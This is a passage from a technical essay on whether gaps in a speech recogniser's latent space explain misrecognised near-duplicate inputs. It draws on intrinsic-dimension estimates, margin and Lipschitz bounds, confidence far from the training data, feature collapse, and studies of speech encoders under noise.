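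Balestriero and colleagues tested this reply with artificial data. They placed points on a one-dimensional curve that bends through more and more dimensions, and the number of points needed to keep new ones inside the hull still grew exponentially. That number depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing the data. When they kept the data in a flat four-dimensional subspace, adding further dimensions around it did not change the number of points needed.

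Their answer holds for convex hulls but not for coverage. If 1,000 training points lie at equal intervals on a circle of radius 1, every other point on the circle is outside the convex hull of the training points, but none is more than about 0.003 from a training point. If the latent vectors of speech lie on a surface of low intrinsic dimension, the training data could cover that surface well while the space around it stays empty. The empty space would then matter only if an input could produce a latent vector off the surface.

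Researchers estimate intrinsic dimension by measuring how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with the radius. On a $d$-dimensional surface with evenly spread points, doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by $2^d$. If the number rises from 10 to 80, the dimension is 3.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension for text are low. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 15 to 22 for the internal vectors of GPT-2 and similar models, which have 768 to 2,048 dimensions. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) reports about 10 to 30 for word vectors with 300 dimensions.

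The evidence for speech is less precise. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of each layer in two speech models, WavLM and Whisper, from 10,000 Librispeech clips. The dimension tended to peak in the middle or later layers. They plot the values without listing them, but their comparison with artificial random features suggests that the layers that best predict brain activity have an intrinsic dimension below about 150. They used only the last vector of each clip, so their estimates may differ from the dimension of individual frames.

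The dimension makes a large difference to coverage. Suppose 173 million frames were spread evenly over a surface and we cut it into exactly as many equal cells as there are frames. The table gives the side of one cell as a share of the full width of the surface:

| Intrinsic dimension | 173 million frames | Ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 150 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
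| 768 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

On a 20-dimensional surface, a typical new frame would still be far from its nearest training frame, and ten times as much data would bring it only slightly closer. A thin surface therefore makes the space much less empty, but the training data still cover it coarsely. Real speech is also unevenly spread, so common sounds have closer neighbours than rare ones.

Estimates of intrinsic dimension are uncertain. Those from very small neighbourhoods mostly reflect noise, and the curvature of the surface distorts those from large ones. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that the common estimators do not track the true dimension of neural representations.

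Linear measures give much higher numbers. Aldeneh, Thilak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automatic Assessment of Self-Supervised Speech Models using Rank*, calculated the effective rank of HuBERT, another speech model with 768 latent dimensions. Effective rank is roughly the number of straight directions in which the data vary substantially. In the ninth layer, it ranged from 441 to 608 at the end of training, depending on the training settings. Aldeneh and colleagues summed the frames of each utterance first, so this is not a measurement of single frames either. A high effective rank and a low intrinsic dimension can occur together because a low-dimensional surface can bend through hundreds of directions. Such data would fail the hull test but could still be well covered.

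### What a decoder does in the holes

*On the Latent Space of Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (Rubenstein, Schölkopf and Tolstikhin, 2018) shows what happens when a deterministic encoder has more latent dimensions than its data need. A Wasserstein auto-encoder learns to reconstruct its inputs while a second term in the loss pushes the latent vectors of the whole dataset, taken together, to match a chosen prior. In a variational autoencoder, the corresponding term applies to each input separately.

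Their first dataset consists of black images with a grey square in the centre. Only the brightness of the square varies, in steps of 0.001, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. They gave the model a two-dimensional latent space and trained it to spread the latent vectors evenly over a box. Because the encoder was deterministic, it could only map the images onto a curve, which curled up to reach as much of the box as possible. A sample of 100 latent vectors looked fairly evenly spread, but a sample of 1,000 clearly showed the curve and the gaps between its turns.

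The decoder was not trained on points in the gaps, but it produced good squares from them too. The problem was that random points from the box did not produce all brightness levels equally often. A random encoder, which mapped each image to a small box instead of a point, did better. It used one dimension for brightness and filled the other with noise.

The second dataset, CelebA, contains photographs of faces. Rubenstein and colleagues scored images decoded from random latent points by FID, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images. They also measured how accurately the model reconstructed unseen photographs. The results for the deterministic encoder were:

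| Latent dimensions | FID of random images | Reconstruction error on unseen photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 75.0 | 6,457 |
| 64 | 71.6 | 6,364 |
| 128 | 76.8 | 6,301 |
| 256 | 147.6 | 6,265 |

They attribute the jump in FID to large holes in the latent space, on which the decoder was never trained. This is an inference, since they did not map the holes in 256 dimensions. The last column matters more for a recogniser. As the number of dimensions grew, the model handled unseen photographs better, even though random points from the same space decoded into worse images. A generator starts from random points, which may well fall into holes, whereas a recogniser only receives the points to which its encoder maps real recordings.

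The random encoder alone did not solve the problem. At 256 dimensions its FID was 139.8, because its widths had shrunk almost to zero in most dimensions, making it nearly deterministic. Adding a penalty that kept the widths closer to 1 lowered the FID to about that of the best deterministic model.

### Neural collapse empties the space between classes

The gap between classes can keep growing if training continues after a classifier labels nearly all its training examples correctly. In what researchers call neural collapse, the latent vectors of each class often contract towards their average, and the class averages move apart until they are equally far from one another. With three classes, the averages end up 120 degrees apart around their common centre.

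A larger empty gap in the latent space can leave more room for error. Suppose the "s" values narrow from 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 to 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01, and the "t" values narrow in the same way around 5. The gap between the two groups grows from 3.8 to 3.98. If the decision boundary is at 3, the smallest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training vector, also grows, from 1.9 to 1.99. A new "s" recording with a latent value of 1.5 is now 0.49 from the nearest training vector instead of 0.40, but it is still labeled correctly.

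This is only a possibility, because unseen recordings may not contract as much as the training data. The classic form of neural collapse also assumes one label per example and equally common classes, and the frames in CTC training meet neither condition.

The closest evidence for speech comes from *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition* (Stephenson, Feather and colleagues, 2020), which trained Deep Speech 2, a recogniser that uses CTC, on the 960 hours of Librispeech. It then took 50 words from the test data, each spoken by 20 people, and measured the cluster that each word formed. In the later layers the clusters had a lower dimension and a smaller radius relative to the distance of their centres from the origin. The clusters also contracted during training, while the dimension of the data as a whole increased. The contraction was only partial, but it extended to recordings that were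 not in the training set. The last layers separated words much more clearly than phonemes, the individual speech sounds.

A point between two clusters of speech sounds may represent an intermediate sound even if no training frame landed there. *[b] = [d]* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) studied self-supervised speech models in 96 languages. Subtracting the vector for [t] from the vector for [d] gives a direction that represents voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords. Adding this direction to the vector for [p] produces [b], and scaling it up or down gives a continuum of voicing.

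### Gaussian noise does not fill the space

Nan and colleagues write that with a variational encoder, the latent space is "largely explored during training", though a high-dimensional Gaussian covers much less of the space than a drawing of a round blob suggests. Luo and colleagues explain that the squared length of a standard Gaussian vector with $N$ dimensions averages $N$ and varies relatively little, so nearly all draws lie close to a sphere of radius $\sqrt{N}$.

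Take an encoder with 128 latent dimensions and a standard deviation of 0.3 in each. Its draws lie at a distance of about

$$0.3 \times \sqrt{128} \approx 3.4$$

from the mean, and about 95% of them are between 3.0 and 3.8 away. Fewer than one draw in $10^{42}$ comes within a distance of 1. The draws form a thin shell around each mean and leave its interior empty.

The draws do not fill the shell either. Two draws for the same frame are typically 4.8 apart, farther from each other than from the mean. One draw per frame in each of 100 passes over the 173 million training frames would give about $1.7 \times 10^{10}$ points. Cutting each of the 128 dimensions in two gives $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ cells, or at least $2 \times 10^{28}$ for every point. Luo and colleagues likewise conclude that noise around training samples can make a decoder more robust near those samples but cannot connect the whole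 space.

If a variational recogniser uses the mean of the distribution to transcribe a new recording, it decodes from a point that the samples drawn during training almost never came near, even though the probability density is highest there.

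## How a near-duplicate input can get the wrong label

Take a recogniser that tells "s" from "t" by a single latent number, $z$. The "s" frames in its training data have values within 0.5 of 0, and the "t" frames have values within 0.5 of 4. Leaving out the other symbols, the output head computes two scores,

$$g_s(z) = 1 - \frac{z}{2}, \qquad g_t(z) = \frac{z}{2} - 1,$$

and outputs the letter with the higher score. The scores are equal at 2, which is therefore the decision boundary, and the space between 0.5 and 3.5 is an empty gap.

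### Every point in the space has a label

The head has no label for unfamiliar values. It labels 1.9 as "s" and 2.1 as "t", although no training frame was closer than 1.4 to either. It also labels −1,000 as "s". Adding CTC's blank would not change this, because the blank is another label with its own score and is not reserved for unknown sounds.

In a real recogniser, the linear head gives each symbol $i$ a score $g_i(z) = w_i \cdot z + b_i$, where $w_i$ is a list of weights and $b_i$ a constant. If two latent vectors get the label "s", so does every vector on the straight line between them, because the gap between the score for "s" and the score for any other symbol changes linearly along that line and is positive at both ends. Without the constants, each symbol's region is a cone that widens endlessly from the origin. *Towards Robust Deep Learning* (Glazunov, 2025) cites a proof that classifiers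 divide their space into such cones. Glazunov suggests that this may explain their overconfidence, since an input that belongs to no known class still falls into some cone.

A gap can only cause an error if a decision boundary runs through it, so the straight-line property makes some gaps harmless. Suppose "s" had a second cluster around −4. The space between −3.5 and −0.5 would be as empty as the space between "s" and "t", but the head would label all of it "s", so an "s" frame that landed there would get the right label.

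### How far the latent vector has to move

Now give the recogniser a near-duplicate of the "s" frame at 0, with an input change $\delta$ of 0.25. As before, a stretch factor of $K$ limits the move in the latent space to $K\delta$. The margin is 2, the distance from 0 to the boundary. The label can change only if

$$K\delta \ge \text{margin},$$

which here means a stretch factor of at least 8.

| Stretch factor | Farthest value towards "t" | Where that is | Label there |
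|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | edge of the "s" cluster | s |
| 5 | 1.25 | gap | s |
| 10 | 2.5 | gap | t |
| 16 | 4 | centre of the "t" cluster | t |

Premise 3 requires a factor above 2, since otherwise the near-duplicate can't leave the "s" cluster. With a factor of 5, the near-duplicate can land in the gap but keeps the right label, because an error requires a factor of at least 8. With a factor of 10, the value can reach 2.5, which is outside the "t" cluster but on its side of the boundary, so the error that Nan and colleagues describe is possible. It is still not certain, because most changes of size 0.25 may move the value less, or away from "t".

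Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the condition for any number of labels. Let $F$ be the whole function from input to scores, $L$ its stretch factor and $y$ the winning label. With ordinary straight-line distances, the label stays the same for every input change up to

$$\frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

In the example, the score gap at $z = 0$ is 2. The head multiplies distances by $1/\sqrt{2}$, so $L = K/\sqrt{2}$ and the guaranteed radius is $2/K$. The radius is 0.4 when $K = 5$ and 0.2 when $K = 10$, so the guarantee covers the input change of 0.25 only when $K = 5$. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) had already used the relation between stretch factor and score gap to train networks with larger guaranteed radii.

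As Brau and colleagues point out, the guarantee is that the label will stay the same, not that it is correct. If the recogniser mislabels the training frame, it will mislabel the near-duplicates too, even without a gap. The guarantee is also too weak to be useful for an ordinary recogniser. The bound of 4,096 calculated earlier for a twelve-layer stack would give a radius of 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. Larger changes may also be harmless, but the calculation cannot rule out an error.

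### The direction of the move

With more than one latent dimension, the direction of a shift matters as much as its length. If the latent vector moves by $h$, the score gap between "s" and "t" changes by $(w_s - w_t) \cdot h$. The "t" score can overtake the "s" score only if

$$(w_t - w_s) \cdot h > g_s(z) - g_t(z),$$

so only the part of the shift that runs along the difference between the two symbols' weights counts.

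With a second latent dimension that the head ignores, a shift of length 2.5 from the centre of the "s" cluster crosses the boundary only if its direction is within about 37 degrees of the direction towards "t". A shift to (2.5, 0) leaves the vector 1 away from the edge of the nearest cluster and gives it the wrong label. A shift to (0, 2.5) leaves it farther from the training data, 2 away from the nearest edge, but it keeps the right label and the probability of "s" does not change.

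In 768 dimensions, a shift of 2.5 in a random direction typically moves the vector only about 0.09 towards any given boundary, less than a twentieth of the margin. This fits Brau and colleagues' observation that perturbations that change the label take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large. But differences between real recordings are not random, and an "s" that sounds slightly more like a "t" may well shift the vector in the direction that the encoder uses to separate the two.

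### Errors without gaps, and gaps without errors

Landing in a gap is neither sufficient nor necessary for an error. The near-duplicate at 1.25 lands in a gap but still gets the right label. With a factor of 16, the near-duplicate can land in the middle of the "t" cluster, surrounded by training frames, and get the wrong label.

If clusters overlap, leaving no gap between them, a small input change can cause an error even when the encoder shrinks distances. For example, if the centre of the "t" cluster moves from 4 to 0.8 and the boundary moves to 0.4, the clusters share the values from 0.3 to 0.5. An "s" frame at 0.3 then has a margin of only 0.1. With a stretch factor of 0.6, the same input change of 0.25 can move the frame to 0.45, where the head labels it "t". Background noise that masks the difference between two sounds could make their clusters overlap in this way.

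A gap does contribute to errors, because the training data don't determine where in the gap the boundary lies. In the original example, any boundary between 0.5 and 3.5 labels every training frame correctly. If training put the boundary at 1, a stretch factor of 5 would be enough to cause an error.

If both letters are equally common, the training loss is lowest with the boundary in the middle of the gap. If "t" frames were instead nine times as common as "s" frames, the loss would be lowest with the boundary at about 0.72, and the near-duplicate at 1.25 would be labelled "t". This calculation treats each cluster as a single point and keeps the scores as steep as they are here. With scores five times as steep, the best boundary would be back at about 1.78. The most common label in a CTC recogniser is the blank, so any such shift would tend to make the recogniser leave letters out of its output.

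In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained five classifiers on the same artificial data, which had a gap with no examples between −2 and 2. In that gap, a classifier could be confident or undecided, depending on the training run. Premise 4 is therefore true. The output in an uncovered region can be wrong because the training data do not determine it, though for the same reason it can also be right.

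### High confidence far from the training data

A recogniser's probabilities do not reliably show whether a latent vector is in an uncovered region. In the example, the head gives "s" a probability of 0.88 at 0, the centre of the "s" cluster, and 0.999994 at −10, far from all training data. At 2.5, in the gap between the clusters, it gives "t" a probability of 0.62. The probability of the chosen label depends on the distance from the boundary, so it is low in a gap that contains the boundary and high in the empty space beyond the clusters.

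Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove a general version of this for whole networks. Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The probability of one of the classes then approaches 1. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The network must be piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into finitely many regions and its scores are linear (plus a constant) in each. Networks with ReLU activations and ordinary convolutional, residual and pooling layers qualify.
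- No two classes may have identical weights within a region, which is hardly ever a problem in a trained network.
- The input must be able to grow without limit.

The proof involves multiplying the input by a growing factor $\alpha$, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. In that region all the scores are linear in $\alpha$, so the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others increases in proportion to $\alpha$, and softmax converts that gap into a probability close to 1.

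Hein and colleagues checked this on image classifiers by scaling up random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the median scaling factor was 8.1. Scaling pushed pixel values outside the valid range, but after they moved the values back into it, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

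The theorem does not cover a Transformer recogniser as a whole, because attention is not piecewise linear and recordings have a maximum loudness. It applies to the linear output head on its own, but where layer normalisation is the encoder's last step, it stops the latent vectors from growing. The theorem also concerns inputs far from the training data, and a near-duplicate is close to them. It is still relevant because it shows that a high probability is no evidence that the training data cover an input. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) make the same point about ordinary output layers in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. They call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with an input's distance from the training data.

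Hein and colleagues prove that if an output head's scores shrink towards zero with distance from the training points, all classes get nearly equal probabilities far away. With the scores $e^{-z^2}$ for "s" and $e^{-(z-4)^2}$ for "t", a latent value of −10 gives each letter a probability of 0.5. The head would still have to output one of them, but its low confidence would serve as a warning.

Extra training examples can also change a model's output in an empty region. Hein and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and taught it to give all ten classes the same probability on noise images. Its average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, and its error rate on normal test images stayed at 8.87%. On unfamiliar photographs from CIFAR-100, which resemble the original training data, its confidence fell only from 76.4% to 76.1%.

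### From one changed frame to a wrong transcript

A wrong label for one frame does not always produce a wrong letter. In an example with three frames and the sharp peaks typical of CTC, frames 1 and 3 give the blank a probability of 0.98, and "s" and "t" 0.01 each. Frame 2 gives "s" 0.90, and "t" and the blank 0.05 each. The probability of the transcript "s", summed over all paths that produce it, is 0.883.

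Suppose that the latent vector of frame 2 crosses the boundary and the probabilities of "s" and "t" swap. The transcript "t" then has a probability of 0.883 and "s" has 0.050, so the change in one frame changes the predicted letter.

The flatter probabilities in the earlier CTC example are more robust. There, frame 2 gave "s" 0.4 and "t" 0.1, and frames 1 and 3 also gave "s" a higher probability than "t". If the two probabilities in frame 2 swap, the transcript "s" is still slightly ahead, at 0.261 against 0.256. The spikes of a trained CTC network concentrate the decision in one frame, so the transcript depends on where that frame's latent vector lies.

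In the example with sharp peaks, other changes have other effects:

| Change in the most likely symbol | Transcript |
|---|---|
| Frame 2 turns from "s" to blank | empty (deletion) |
| Frame 3 turns from blank to "t" | "st" (insertion) |
| Frame 3 turns from blank to "s" | "s" (no change) |

The last change is harmless because CTC merges neighbouring copies of the same symbol. For "superseded" to become "superteded", "t" has to score higher than both "s" and the blank in the frame that carries the spike. Even then, a recogniser that combines the CTC probabilities with a language model may correct the error, because "superteded" is not a word.

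So far, the example has treated each frame as a separate input. But a Transformer's attention takes a weighted average over the whole recording, so a change in one frame can affect the latent vectors of all the others. If the 49 frames in one second of audio have equal weights, changing one frame's value by 0.25 shifts the average by about 0.005 at every position. If a position gives half its weight to the changed frame, its average shifts by 0.125. The weights may change too, and every further layer mixes the results again, so a cough during one word can alter the labels in the next.

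For the same reason, the input change in the margin condition has to be measured over the whole recording. If background noise changes each of 49 frames by 0.25, the total straight-line change is $0.25 \times \sqrt{49} = 1.75$. An encoder with a stretch factor of 5 could then, in the worst case, move a single frame's latent vector by 8.75, more than four times the margin. The example by Nan and colleagues follows only one frame, but an "s" that sounds the same in two recordings is a near-duplicate in their sense only if the rest of the recordings are also close. Context can also help, since unchanged neighbouring frames may keep the latent vector on the right side of the boundary.

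### Unfamiliar inputs inside well-covered clusters

An unfamiliar input can also get a wrong label without coming near a gap. Suppose the latent value in the example depends only on how much high-frequency hiss a frame contains. A frame of a boiling kettle with as much hiss as a typical "s" gets the latent value 0, the centre of the "s" cluster. The recogniser outputs "s" with the same confidence as for real speech.

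In feature collapse, the encoder maps unfamiliar inputs to the same place as familiar ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that separates two groups of points in a plane. Without constraints, the network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both groups landed on top of one of them. The network needed only one direction to tell the groups apart, so it could discard the other.

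The errors in the gap come from an encoder that stretches distances too much, whereas feature collapse comes from one that shrinks them too much. Liu and colleagues therefore want limits on both sides:

$$L_1 \|x - x'\| \le \|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L_2 \|x - x'\|.$$

One method limits how much a network can shrink or stretch the distances between inputs. It uses layers that add a correction to their input, as Transformer layers do, and keeps the stretch factor of each correction at or below some $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is less than 1, each layer multiplies distances by at least $1 - \alpha$ and at most $1 + \alpha$. With twelve layers and $\alpha = 0.5$, these bounds still allow the network to shrink a distance to about 0.0002 times its original size or stretch it to about 130 times. The method also uses an output layer whose uncertainty, unlike that of an ordinary one, grows with the distance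 from the training vectors.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a language model that sorts users' requests into 150 services. They mixed in 1,500 requests that belonged to none of the services and measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. The method raised AUROC from 0.897 to 0.969. On CIFAR-10, it also improved the detection of unfamiliar images, but accuracy on corrupted versions of the familiar images rose only from 72.9% to 74.6%. An encoder that preserves distances makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect but does little to help the model label them correctly.

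Van Amersfoort and colleagues report a larger difference for another method. Its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from photographs of house numbers rose from 0.498, which is no better than chance, to 0.959 with the two-sided limit. But the two versions also used different network designs, so the limit may not account for the whole improvement. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) attributes most of the protection against collapse to connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. It also reports that requiring the model to reconstruct its inputs did not prevent collapse.

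Ordinary test accuracy does not show whether a network has this problem. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) describes two small networks that both reached about 99% accuracy, although one of them showed feature collapse.

However, a recogniser can't preserve all distances, because it has to ignore many differences between recordings. It should map an "s" in a new accent to the middle of its "s" cluster. But if the accent's "s" resembles the training speakers' "t", the same tolerance could put it in the middle of the "t" cluster. The transcript would then contain the same error as in the example by Nan and colleagues, but the latent vector would be in a well-covered region. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that the two-sided limit depends on a measure of input distance, which is hard to choose for complex data. For speech, the measure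 would have to count a change of consonant as large and a change of speaker as small.

### Holes as a warning signal

Glazunov reports that in his variational models of images, unfamiliar images mostly landed in holes in the latent space, and he used this to detect them. This is nearly the opposite of feature collapse. One of the propositions accompanying his thesis is that holes, often considered undesirable, enable a model to deal with unfamiliar inputs.

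In Glazunov's simplest experiment, the latent space was the surface of a sphere and the training images were handwritten zeros and ones. The two digits formed separate clusters. When he gave the encoder images of nines, most of them landed in the empty area between the clusters.

To detect such cases, he draws several latent vectors from the encoder's distribution for an image and computes the log-probability the decoder gives the image from each one. If the log-probabilities vary a lot, he takes the image to be in a hole, because small steps in the latent space change the output strongly. With all digits except zero and one as the unfamiliar images, the AUROC was 0.89. For larger latent spaces, he limited the encoder's stretch factor so that all images had to share a bounded region. A model trained on pictures of clothing then detected handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.997, and one trained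 on CIFAR-10 detected house numbers with 0.918.

The detection results are strong, but they are weaker evidence about where the images land, because the score can also be high when the model reconstructs an image badly. Under a Gaussian likelihood with a standard deviation of 1, raising a pixel's error from 1 to 1.1 lowers the log-probability by about 0.1, while raising it from 10 to 10.1 lowers it by about 1. An unfamiliar image could therefore get a high score even in a smooth part of the space. When Glazunov made the decoder smoother, detection got worse, as his explanation predicts, but smoothing reduces the variation that the score measures, whatever causes that variation. The sphere experiment, in which the positions are visible, is the most direct evidence for the holes.

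The finding also depends on the bounded space. Glazunov found that without the limit, the encoder placed unfamiliar images arbitrarily, some far from the familiar ones and others close to the centre. A variational encoder can therefore place unfamiliar inputs among familiar ones too.

Another difference is that his encoders had to preserve enough information to reconstruct an image, whereas a recogniser's encoder trained on transcripts needs to keep only what helps predict the text. Feature collapse is therefore a more obvious risk for a recogniser, although pretraining on unlabelled audio may preserve some of the information that would be lost by training on transcripts alone.

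If an unfamiliar sound lands in a gap, the recogniser could flag it by its distance from the nearest training vector. In the example with "s" and "t", the wrongly labelled value 2.5 is 1 away from the nearest cluster, and the correctly labelled value 1.25 is 0.75 away. A threshold of 0.6 would catch the error but would also reject the correct "s". It would never flag the kettle, because the kettle's distance is zero.

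## Evidence from speech

A direct test of the claim by Nan and colleagues would check whether a recogniser misreads new frames more often when they land far from the nearest training frames. To show that distance causes the errors, researchers would also have to move the distant vectors, or add training frames around them, and see whether the errors disappear. A limited search of preprints found no study that compares a recogniser's errors with the distance to the nearest training frames. The existing studies measure other distances, or change the vectors without measuring coverage.

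### Distance to the nearest training frames

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-CTC*, computed the relevant distances but used them to improve a recogniser trained with CTC. For each training frame, they stored a latent vector from the last encoder layer and the symbol that the recogniser gave the frame. For each new frame, they retrieved the 1,024 nearest stored frames and took a weighted vote of their symbols, with closer frames counting more. They then mixed the result with the recogniser's own probabilities.

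Leaving out the frames labelled blank lowered the character error rate on AISHELL-1, a set of 178 hours of Mandarin speech, from 5.18% to 4.73%. Substitutions, as in "superteded", fell from 5,185 to 4,717. Keeping the blank frames raised deletions from 140 to 252, because the many blanks sometimes outweighed a character.

On balance, the nearest training frames corrected about one substitution in eleven. The decision boundary was in the wrong place for those frames, but the frames could have been in either a gap or a crowded region. The vote does not show which, because it depends only on the differences between distances. If all 1,024 neighbours were farther away by the same amount, the result would not change. Zhou and colleagues do not report whether misread frames were farther from the training data than the others.

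The choice of vector also mattered. The error rate was 5.17%, almost the same as without retrieval, when the vectors came from just before a layer normalisation instead of just after it. Anyone who repeats the experiment to look for gaps could therefore get different results from two neighbouring points in the same layer.

In another experiment, they took a recogniser trained on 10,000 hours of Mandarin and stored vectors from untranscribed recordings of the speech it would be tested on, including several regional dialects. The average error rate fell only from 24.65% to 23.65%. Adding stored points near the unfamiliar speech therefore helped little, but the labels on those points were the recogniser's own guesses, and many were wrong.

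Two other studies also use nearest neighbours. In *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Bukhsh and Saeed (2022) detect unfamiliar audio by its distance from familiar audio in a model's feature space, and report better detection than earlier techniques. This is evidence that unfamiliar sounds often land far from familiar ones, though the detector does not transcribe audio. *kNN For Whisper And Its Effect On Bias And Speaker Adaptation* (2024) reports that retrieval also improves Whisper, an OpenAI recogniser that generates its transcript one token at a time.

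### Scattered phonemes

Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, relate distances to errors for individual speech sounds, but their distances are between samples from the same speaker, not between new frames and training frames. They used six speech encoders and recordings of 951 people. For each speaker and phoneme, they took 30 samples and measured each one's distance from its three nearest neighbours among the other 29. They also trained a linear classifier to recognise the phonemes from their vectors.

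With every encoder, the classifier did worse on phonemes whose samples were farther apart. Children's samples were more scattered than adults', and the classifier made more errors on them. The same was true of African-American speakers compared with white speakers.

A classifier can make more errors on one group of speakers for two reasons. The group's "s" cluster may lie in a different place from the one the classifier learned, or it may lie in the right place but spread so widely that more of its vectors cross the boundary. If the cluster has moved, a classifier trained only on that group should do better. Herron and colleagues tested this, keeping the total number of speakers constant. A classifier trained only on children was no better at classifying speech from new children than one trained on children and adults together. Training on a single accent group helped slightly, mostly in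 the early layers.

The result for children is hard to explain by coverage, because the classifier trained on children had all its training points where children's vectors lie and still did no better. Scatter is the more likely problem, and it can cause errors without a gap. Herron and colleagues also conclude that scatter matters more than displacement, though they have no causal evidence. They located the phonemes in the recordings automatically, and a mistake in locating one could make a sample both distant from its neighbours and hard to classify.

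Noise may move clusters more than it widens them. *E-BATS* (2025) uses FID to compare the vectors of whole recordings with those from the source data. FID has one term for the shift in the average and one for the change in spread. Under various kinds of noise, the shift term was four to eight times as large as the spread term. For changes in speaking style, it was twice as large.

### Large shifts that do little harm

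Researchers can make a near-duplicate of any recording by adding noise to it. Kovalev and Manocha (2026) did this in *Quieter Than the Room* to test eight encoders from the HuBERT, WavLM, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper families. They froze the encoders and trained output heads on clean audio for four tasks: transcribing speech, identifying a spoken command, verifying a speaker and recognising an emotion. Then they added sounds such as white noise, church bells, sheep or a ticking clock.

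To measure how far a sound moved a clip in the latent space, they averaged the vectors of all its frames. With $e$ for the average of the clean clip and $e'$ for that of the noisy one, the shift is the cosine distance

$$d(e, e') = 1 - \frac{e \cdot e'}{\|e\| \, \|e'\|},$$

which is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. This is a distance from the clean version of the same clip. The clean version may itself be far from any training recording.

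Even very quiet sounds moved the vectors noticeably. Kovalev and Manocha compared this movement with the difference between two recordings of an actor saying the same sentence in the same manner. In the HuBERT and WavLM encoders, steady noise in the pauses moved the average as much as a second take did, even though the noise was 24 to 34 decibels below the recording's own background sound and had only about 1/1,200 to 1/4,000 of the speech's amplitude.

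These encoders are therefore steep around ordinary recordings, as premise 3 requires. But when the added sound was at least 40 decibels below the speech, average performance on each task fell by less than one percentage point. The output heads still labelled almost all of the near-duplicates as before, even though they had moved in the latent space.

With louder sounds, the size of the shift predicted the loss on each task well. Kovalev and Manocha played seven sounds throughout the recordings and ranked them by the shift they caused and by the loss on each task. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are identical, averaged 0.81 over the four tasks at 20 decibels, where the speech has ten times the amplitude of the added sound, and 0.88 at 0 decibels, where the two are equal. Ranking the sounds by the share of time they were active gave only 0.65 to 0.70.

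This could mean that distance causes errors, or that a sound covering more of the speech both moves the vectors and hides the words. To separate these explanations, Kovalev and Manocha placed the same sounds either only in the speech or only in the pauses. At 30 decibels, sounds in the pauses nearly always shifted the vectors more, but sounds in the speech usually hurt performance more on every task except emotion recognition. At 20 decibels, sounds that were active most of the time raised the word error rate by 5.6 points when they overlapped the speech and by 0.5 points when they fell in the pauses.

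If distance alone caused errors, the larger shift would have done more harm. An invented example shows how the opposite can happen. Suppose half the frames of a clip are speech, with a margin of 2, and half are pauses, with a margin of 6 because they only have to keep their blank label. All shifts are towards the nearest boundary:

| Position of the noise | Shift of speech frames | Shift of pause frames | Average shift | Wrong labels |
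|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the pauses | 0.5 | 4 | 2.25 | none |
| In the speech | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | all speech frames |

Kovalev and Manocha point out that the direction of a shift may matter too. They did not measure direction, but they measured the size of the shift again at the input of the task head, which combines several encoder layers. For white noise and spoken commands, noise in the pauses had first caused a shift 2.4 times as large as noise in the speech did. At the head's input the ratio was 1.7, although noise in the speech still did more damage.

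Noise in the pauses also shifts the speech frames. When Kovalev and Manocha averaged only speech frames that contained none of the added sound, the shift was typically 0.28 times that of the whole clip. They did not compare the shift of individual speech frames between the two placements. The experiment therefore shows that a clip's average shift is not enough to explain the errors, but each frame's distance might still predict the errors in that frame.

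Results in *Analyzing Speech Condition Effects in Dysarthric ASR* (2026) show a similar mismatch without added noise. The study compares dysarthric speech, which is hard to understand because of a disorder of muscle control, with two kinds of synthetic speech that use the same words. Whisper got 90% of characters wrong in the dysarthric recordings, 36% in resynthesised versions of them and 30% in ordinary synthetic speech. In the eighth layer, the dysarthric and resynthesised recordings were 0.049 apart, and the two kinds of synthetic speech were 0.053 apart. The distances were almost equal, but the error rates differed by 54 points in the first pair and 7 in the second. The study does not interpret the absolute distances, because averages over whole clips tend to lie close together whatever the clips contain.

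### Changes in the neighbourhood of a frame

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues looked at individual frames, in an analysis they call GRIDS. They measured local intrinsic dimension, which applies the idea of counting neighbours at growing distances to the surroundings of a single point. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the distances from a frame to its $k$ nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

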